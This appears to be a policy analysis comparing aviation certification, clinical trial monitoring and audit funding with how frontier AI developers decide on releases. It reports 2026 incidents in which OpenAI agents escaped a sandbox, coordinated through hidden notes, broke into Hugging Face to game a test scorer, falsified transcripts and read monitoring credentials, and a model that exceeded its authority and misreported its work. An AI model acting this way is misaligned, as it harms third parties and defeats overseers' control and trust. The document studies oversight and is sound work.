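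In 2013 Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function would lead to more certification work and more pilot training, so they decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system. The delegated representative they consulted agreed, even though that person's job was to protect the FAA's interests, which included knowing that the function was new.

The committee's staff also documented pressure on the unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training.

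FAA managers were part of the failure. FAA specialists wanted Boeing to better protect the MAX's rudder cables against fragments from a broken engine, but their managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. How well an approval requirement works depends on who gives the approval, and FAA managers could overrule the specialists who objected.

The committee's Republican members did not endorse the report. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had also been less critical in January 2020, finding that delegation was generally effective and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. Those findings are a fair defence of delegation as a method, but they do not address the evidence about the 2012 simulator test, which the FAA could not consider because nobody told the agency about it.

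The months between the crashes show that it is harder to stop an aircraft already in service than to withhold approval. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than China and the European Union. The grounding shifted the burden of proof to Boeing, which took 20 months to win approval to return the aircraft to service.

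### Protections for delegated staff since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but gave the people doing the work more protection:

- The FAA must approve each new member of the delegated unit at a manufacturer of large airliners.
- Supervisors at these manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with a unit member's findings, for example by harassing or threatening her.
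- Unit members can speak to the FAA directly, and the manufacturer cannot forbid it.
- The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command.

The act also created a panel of outside experts to review delegation at manufacturers. In February 2024 the panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. The FAA had gained control over who joined the unit, but Boeing still paid its members, and the panel found that managers could still retaliate through a member's salary or furlough ranking.

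The pressure had not gone away by late 2023 and early 2024, according to the FAA. In September 2025 the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, alleging, among other things, that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had concluded that the aircraft did not comply. The sum is trivial for Boeing, but the regulator learned of the alleged pressure, whereas it had not learned of the 2012 simulator result.

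The FAA has nonetheless kept delegating. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787. Each aircraft needs a certificate before delivery. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks, so the agency still sees a regular sample of finished aircraft itself.

### Decision rights at OpenAI

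Boeing's delegated staff were under pressure, but their signatures were still required. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less authority. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it can decide whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, but it can only make recommendations about releases. The chief executive or a delegate can decide without waiting for those recommendations, because the group cannot "filibuster". The same executives appoint the group's members and chair.

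The board's Safety and Security Committee has more authority over releases. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it gave the committee, together with the full board, the power to delay a release until the committee's concerns were resolved, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring, it went further and agreed that the committee could require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

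The committee formally has a veto, but the chief executive's decision stands unless the directors act. The committee's members have other jobs, and it depends on management for most of its information.

The framework also contains a rule that should stop work automatically. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

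The release of OpenAI's Astra model tested that expectation. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

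OpenAI does not appear to have published a new *Preparedness Framework* by 18 November 2026, three months after it announced the rewrite. It can argue, perhaps correctly, that the September posts, which described the safeguards required for critical capabilities, met the condition for continuing. But the executives who wanted to release Astra also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and they can change the framework after hearing the advisory group's recommendation. Boeing, by contrast, could not rewrite the FAA's rules, although it had great influence over how the FAA applied them.

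Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but again OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

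OpenAI's more recent proposals come closer to requiring approval. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company eventually wants developers to produce a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. It acknowledged that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

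By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The reviewers have the power to withhold approval if they can refuse and management cannot bypass them. However, the company did not identify the reviewers, and it said that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

### Anthropic's approval path and its pledge to pause

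Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. If both had to agree, the officer in effect had a veto, though the policy did not state this explicitly. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Such notice lets the board and the Trust object but does not require the company to wait for their answer.

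The Trust's strongest power is its ability to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. This indirect power could change the company's course over months or years, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch next week. When the case for a release rests partly on marginal risk, the Trust and the board must approve it. That rule brings Anthropic the closest of the five developers to requiring approval from people without a financial interest. However, management writes the case and can probably influence whether it relies on marginal risk.

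Anthropic's earlier policies also committed it to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that pledge in its February 2026 rewrite and now contemplates a pause mainly when it has a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

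This argument is serious, and it would apply to any single developer. But the pledge also strengthened the Responsible Scaling Officer's position. An officer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could have pointed to a published promise, and the dispute would have been about whether the safeguards met the standard. Under the new policy, the officer would also have to persuade colleagues that pausing was wise given what competitors were doing, a question on which research and product leaders have strong views.

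### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has the clearest approval requirement of the other three. A model that reaches one of the framework's Critical Capability Levels can go to general release only after a corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

Meta's framework rules out releasing a high-risk model, but senior leaders decide the model's risk level. xAI's framework listed a temporary full shutdown as a possible response to an imminent threat, but did not assign the decision to anyone.

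| Who holds the power | Power over a release | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Withhold approval | The aircraft cannot enter service |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Management can decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay or halt | The release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's Trust and board, where the case rests on marginal risk | Withhold approval | The release waits |
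| Google DeepMind's governance bodies, for models at a Critical Capability Level | Withhold approval | General release waits |
| Meta's senior leaders | Decide | The release waits |

The table describes the rules as written. Google DeepMind's row looks as strong as the FAA's, but the people who approve a release at Google DeepMind work for the company that wants to release the model.

### The stops of 2026

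OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the first instance, in August, may have been the earliest public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | Reason given | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Possible Critical cyber capability | OpenAI |
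| 18 August (announced) | Two weeks of training to prepare models for release; its largest planned training run was on hold | Capabilities moving faster than safety work | Sam Altman and other leaders |
| From 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | OpenAI |
| 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

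The August measures delayed OpenAI's work while at least one competitor carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. It also reported that only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, which made a delay more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* added that many Astra and cyber research jobs remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

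In September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted work with its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese).

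OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety staff can affect a commercial decision. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission or inaccurately described what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users. She also said that OpenAI had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, which customers presumably wanted, but had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions.

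None of the coverage identifies the person who decided. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) both attribute the decision to OpenAI. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated should have made it. Given Jain's explanation, her team's tests probably led to the decision, but she may have recommended it over others' objections or been explaining a choice that everyone already supported. OpenAI has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board committee was involved.

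The committee's record is equally hard to assess. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it could request delays. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

### A test for stopping power

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. A body that can only warn or recommend does not have control under this definition.

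The paper poses three questions that any developer could answer in public: who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer to each needs four things:

- a named person who owns the decision;
- the date when the arrangement took effect;
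- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that it has done neither.

The last requirement is useful because the power to stop work may fail if nobody has tested it. A company could give its safety chief a veto and find two years later that she does not know how to shut down a training run at a weekend, or that the engineers on duty will not take the order from her.

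OpenAI does fairly well on parts of this test. It has used its ability to stop more than once, and the dates and durations of the main pauses are public. It has also built a "control room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. But Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish such technical control from institutional control, which concerns who has the information, authority, independence and time to give the order. In September, more than two hours passed between the first alert and the end of the run, and a faster shutdown mechanism would have helped only after somebody had decided to use it.

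OpenAI does badly at naming who owns a decision, and it has not published how often a challenge from safety staff changed one. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider that number more informative than a count of stops. They have a point, because a company that often stops projects may be starting too many dangerous ones. A useful record of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision would show whether Jain's team recommended a delay before or after management began to have doubts, who made the final call, and whether anyone senior argued for releasing the model in October.

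The FAA clearly passes the test, since it kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, which cost airlines and Boeing money. Anthropic would find it harder to pass on the evidence available here, because it has dropped its general pledge to pause and there is no publicly documented case of the Trust refusing approval.

The paper's main method was to compare 50 older mechanisms, such as referees, countersignatures and stock exchange trading halts. These began small, but that does not prove that a published answer from an AI developer would lead to anything stronger. Naming individuals could also make executives defensive, so that they approve only what lawyers have cleared and write down as little as possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to limit this by judging decisions on whether they were reasonable at the time rather than on how they turned out.

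They also treat publication as a first step, followed by a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and then a law.

### Outside powers over a model

No government requires approval before a frontier developer releases a model in the way that the FAA does for an airliner. The nearest American arrangement is voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release. A developer that takes part may learn about a serious flaw, and might find it awkward to ignore an official warning. But officials can only advise, so the developer can release the model anyway.

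The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. It commits them to an internal team that checks their controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the committee oversees the work and receives reports, but it has no stated power to block a release.

The European Union has more authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a frontier model.

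This power resembles the FAA's ability to ground an aircraft more than its ability to refuse a type certificate. A developer can launch first, and the Commission then has to gather evidence and justify intervening, perhaps while millions of people are using the model. The FAA was in the same position after the first MAX crash, and it was slow to act. The EU power also applies to the European market, so it would do little about a dangerous model that a developer in California used only internally.

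Requiring approval before release would remove one of the main arguments against pausing, because the requirement would apply to every developer in the market. It would also avoid some of the legal risk companies face when they slow down together. Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development.

But an approval authority for AI would face a worse version of the FAA's staffing problem. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work for developers, so a new agency would soon be tempted to let developers' employees make findings on its behalf. It could start with the protections that Congress added after the 737 MAX crashes: approve each delegated evaluator, let evaluators contact the agency directly and penalise managers who interfere. To fix the weakness that the 2024 panel found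 at Boeing, it would also have to prevent developers from controlling the evaluators' salaries.

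## Who sees the safety evidence first: clinical trial monitoring and AI training runs

If a company tests its own product and chooses which results to share, an official with the power to stop the product may never learn that it is dangerous, as the FAA's experience with Boeing showed. Large clinical trials address this problem by letting outsiders see the results before the company does.

### How a data monitoring committee works

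Suppose a drug company is testing a heart drug on 4,000 patients, half of whom take the drug and half a placebo. To keep the comparison fair, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. Some patients die during the trial, and someone has to check whether the drug is killing them. The company appoints a data monitoring committee of outside experts to compare the two groups as results come in. If the company did this itself, it would learn how its drug was performing while it could still change the trial. The committee is often the only group with access to the comparison during the trial, according to *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

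The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, sets out how these committees should operate in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Advisers to the National Institutes of Health first recommended formal committees for large trials in 1967. They recognised that somebody must look at early results to protect patients, but that the people who designed and run a trial may not be fully objective about those results.

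The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, chooses the committee's members. The committee usually consists of at least one statistician and doctors who know the disease. Members should have no serious conflict of interest, which normally excludes people with a financial stake in the drug and doctors enrolling patients in the trial. A charter sets out when the committee meets, what its reports contain, whether they name the treatments or use codes, and which statistical methods apply.

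The monitoring committee can only recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, so it has little more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But even without a veto, its advice is hard to ignore, because the sponsor knows that outside experts have seen the data on deaths and that the FDA will probably examine the same data if the company applies to sell the drug.

A sponsor that has not seen the interim results is also freer to change the trial while it is running. If another company's trial showed halfway through that similar drugs damage the kidneys of diabetics, the sponsor might want to stop enrolling diabetics. Nobody could accuse it of removing patients who were doing badly, because it would not know how they were doing. The FDA warns that a sponsor who had seen the interim comparison could not help being influenced by it, and that the change would damage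 the trial's credibility.

American regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA's guidance is not binding and does not recommend a committee in most cases. It suggests one mainly for trials that are large and long, trials that involve fragile patients, and trials where early results could make it unethical to continue.

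In February 2024 the FDA published *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, a draft replacement for its 2006 guidance. It was still a draft in July 2026, so the 2006 guidance appears to remain current. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) explained that the FDA was responding to wider use of the committees, some of which now oversee a drug's entire development programme.

### A stopping rule fixed in advance

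The committee in the heart trial plans to look at the data four times, after every 1,000 patients. At each look, its statistician calculates a z-score, which compares the difference in death rates with the variation that chance alone would typically produce. If the drug does nothing, a single test will give a score outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, a risk of a false positive that researchers conventionally accept.

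Each extra look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, someone who applies the 1.96 test at each of the four looks and stops the first time a result passes will still find one about 13% of the time.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that requires more extreme results early in a trial than later. For four equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the boundary at look *k* is 2.024 × √(4/*k*).

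| Look | Patients so far | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Cumulative false-positive rate when testing at 1.96 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.86 | 8% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2.34 | 11% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.02 | 13% |

At the first look, 60 of the 500 patients on the placebo have died and 40 of the 500 on the drug, which gives a z-score of about 2.1. A sponsor using the 1.96 test could stop the trial and announce that its drug cuts deaths by a third. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the trial continues because the score would have to reach 4.05, which would take roughly 70 deaths against 30. If the final count is 220 deaths against 180, the z-score is again about 2.1, which is enough under the rule at the final look. The sponsor can then claim that its drug works, with an 18% reduction in deaths.

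A sponsor that could see the results and choose when to stop the trial could benefit without lying. If the first look showed 20 fewer deaths, it could sincerely argue that the evidence was convincing and that waiting would deprive patients of a good drug. If the first look went badly, it could argue just as sincerely that 1,000 patients were too few to judge. The rule removes this choice because the committee and the sponsor agreed on the numbers before anyone knew whom they would favour.

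Committees combine the boundaries with their own judgment about side effects and evidence from other trials. They commonly need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would need strong evidence to declare a model safe, but would have to pause on much weaker evidence of harm.

### Who controls the evidence in AI development

A frontier developer designs its own safety tests, sees the results first, interprets them and can revise the thresholds they are judged against. Developers' frameworks and system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, contain examples of each.

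In its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI rated the model's risk from persuasion as medium. In April the company removed persuasion from the categories that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks, and planned to handle it through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. There is a case for the change, since persuasion is hard to test and differs from helping someone build a weapon, but OpenAI itself decided to stop tracking a risk for which its own model had been rated medium.

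Outsiders may have to wait for safety results even after a model is available. Google gave the public access to an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. A developer may publish no report on a model it uses only internally.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much can depend on interpretation. The company had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level AI researcher. Most of the automated tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could do so. They probably knew the model's weaknesses better than anyone, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it.

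Developers also revise their standards close to a release. In May 2025, about a week before it announced that Claude Opus 4 would have stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Few companies could reliably stop such an insider, so the new standard may have been more realistic about what Anthropic could achieve. But by then the company had presumably seen most of the model's test results and knew which protections it had ready. A drug sponsor can also amend a trial, but it cannot fit the amendment to an interim comparison it has not seen.

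Constantin reported that OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in its rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework*. This could limit the company's discretion if those organisations can object to a change, not just comment on it.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran copies of the models as agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Hundreds of agents escaped the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

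OpenAI gave its account in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left notes for each other on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May an internal team saw both kinds of activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
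| 4–6 July | The agents' activity made the service crash | Responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

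OpenAI's staff therefore had evidence of unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the attack. A scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly concluded that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit, according to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

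The responders who investigated the June alert found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. But OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or see why it mattered. Those leaders approved fixes for the flaw that had let agents take over the service, and the evaluations resumed. Agents set up a new board on 8 July.

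A written rule might have helped here more than extra expertise. Nobody could reasonably have drafted a rule in April about agents leaving notes for each other in a software store. But the environment was supposed to keep certain agents off the internet, so an obvious rule would have been to stop the run after any unauthorised access until someone senior had investigated. The events of 26 May would have triggered it. Without it, the people on duty had to decide each time whether something odd was serious enough to interrupt their colleagues' work.

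OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Security tools watched the network, but the company's system for reading models' written reasoning focused on internal coding, not research runs. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities. If a developer decides how closely to watch a model based on its own estimate of the danger, it may miss evidence that the estimate is wrong.

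OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but it is the company's own, and the staff who received the alert on 27 June let the evaluation continue.

Accounts of who told whom differ slightly. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison described this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its responsibility. OpenAI's report says the company informed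 Hugging Face. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face but needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what its agents had done.

Since the attack, OpenAI has adopted something close to a stopping rule. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

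The rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI can change it, and employees apply it to their colleagues' work. When a model reached the internet in September, staff took far longer than 30 minutes to stop the run. However, OpenAI was still extending the new monitoring in late August and may not have fully applied the rule yet.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis.

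About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks they could not complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to trick the test's automatic scorer. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It would have been hard for OpenAI to explain the data more favourably, because the researchers also documented agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

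OpenAI set the terms of the review. It limited the researchers to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR gives a start date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The review excluded the events of May and OpenAI's investigation and response. The researchers could not examine why the team that noticed the internet access in May did not stop it, or why staff let the evaluation continue in June. Those decisions matter most for judging OpenAI's safety function, and the public has only the company's account of them.

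OpenAI also selected the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, so the researchers paraphrased others. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgment calls while drafting, although it stands by its conclusions.

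OpenAI deserves some credit for expanding the review. It was planned as two days on site, but when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. METR found the company very forthcoming and considered the exercise an excellent precedent.

The researchers also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the researchers.

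A data monitoring committee knows before a trial begins which results it will receive and when, but METR had to negotiate its access after the harm was done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would give outsiders a regular role, though still after an incident. The embedded assessors that OpenAI named in November might see problems earlier.

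### California's allegations

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, presents the same events much less sympathetically. No court has ruled on its claims. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of its agents' escape in the weeks before the attack, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests.

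OpenAI's technical report supports part of the first allegation, since it describes the signs in May and June and the decision to continue. But it contains no evidence that anyone at OpenAI understood the danger and went ahead anyway. The state would need internal messages or testimony to prove that someone ignored the signs rather than missed them.

The state has had trouble getting such evidence. According to the complaint, the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, but the company refused to provide details of all the incidents. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly supplied some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the public cannot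 tell without the details, and neither can the state if the allegation is true.

OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards.

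The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, but the company looked for it only after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone.

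### Where the comparison breaks down

A clinical trial usually has one main endpoint, such as death within three years, and its statistician can calculate the stopping boundary for that endpoint before the first patient enrols. An AI training run can produce many dangerous abilities and habits, including some that nobody thought to test for, so a stopping rule based on a single number would miss most of them.

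Trials also have a control group. If 60 patients die on the placebo and 40 on the drug, the comparison separates the drug's effect from deaths that would have happened anyway. Developers can make a similar comparison for narrow questions, such as how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without a model's help. But they cannot measure the effect of a dangerous tendency by training an otherwise identical model without it.

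The most important difference is that a drug company can recruit patients, supply pills and pay hospitals without knowing which group is doing better, whereas AI engineers training a model need its test results to find faults and decide what to change next. Withholding those results from the developer would stop development and might make the model less safe.

Unlike a heart drug, an AI model can also interfere with the evidence about it. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently as small experiments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, agents were able to read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An outside committee for AI would need records that neither the developer nor the model could alter.

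It would also have to work faster. A trial committee may meet every few months, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The FDA recognises a milder version of this problem in short trials, where patients could be harmed before a committee can meet. It suggests pausing these trials so the committee can review the results before another group of patients enrols. An AI developer could pause for outside review at fixed points in a large training run, or before turning off safeguards for a cyber evaluation.

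Although the developer has to see its own results, outsiders could see them at the same time. The developer could also agree its thresholds with the outsiders before a run begins and change them during the run only with the outsiders' consent. As in medicine, it could reserve these measures for the most dangerous work, such as training its most capable models and testing them with safeguards turned off. However, the outsiders would learn trade secrets, and their computers would become another target for thieves.

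If a committee of this kind had been monitoring OpenAI in 2026, it would have received the reports of internet access in May, the alert in June and the news in July that agents had taken over an internal service. Its members might have misread the May reports, as OpenAI's own staff did. But by 7 July they would have had all three pieces of evidence, and OpenAI would have had to explain to them why it was safe to restart the evaluations.

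## Money, staff and computing power reserved for safety

People who can see the safety evidence also need the resources to study it. METR's researchers relied on free access to OpenAI's models to work through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. A developer's own safety staff depend on management for their salaries and for compute, which is time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

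Suppose a head of safety has a protected job and must approve every release. She wants to test whether a new model hides some of its abilities during tests, which would take 2,000 GPUs for three weeks. The research department needs its GPUs for the next model and lets her have only 200. Her test would then take 30 weeks, but the launch is in four. She can run a much smaller test or refuse approval without evidence of a problem. Nobody has overruled her or threatened her job, and the executives can truthfully say that she found no problem.

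### Ways to protect a budget

A company or a regulator can protect a budget in at least three ways:

- **Fix the amount in advance.** The company promises a sum, or a share of its resources, before it knows what else it will want them for. OpenAI did this in 2023, when it promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling very advanced AI.
- **Let a body outside management set the amount.** Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives this power to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts.
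- **Require the company to fund whatever a task needs.** The Basel Committee expects a bank's risk function to have sufficient resources, without naming a figure.

Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company listed in the United States must pay what its audit committee considers appropriate for the outside auditor and any advisers the committee hires. For example, if the committee suspects that managers have invented sales, it can hire forensic accountants for $3 million, and the finance director cannot refuse to pay because he thinks the bill is too high. The rule would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they listed their shares in the United States, but it would guarantee money only for checking their accounts, not their models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have a similar right to order tests at the company's expense.

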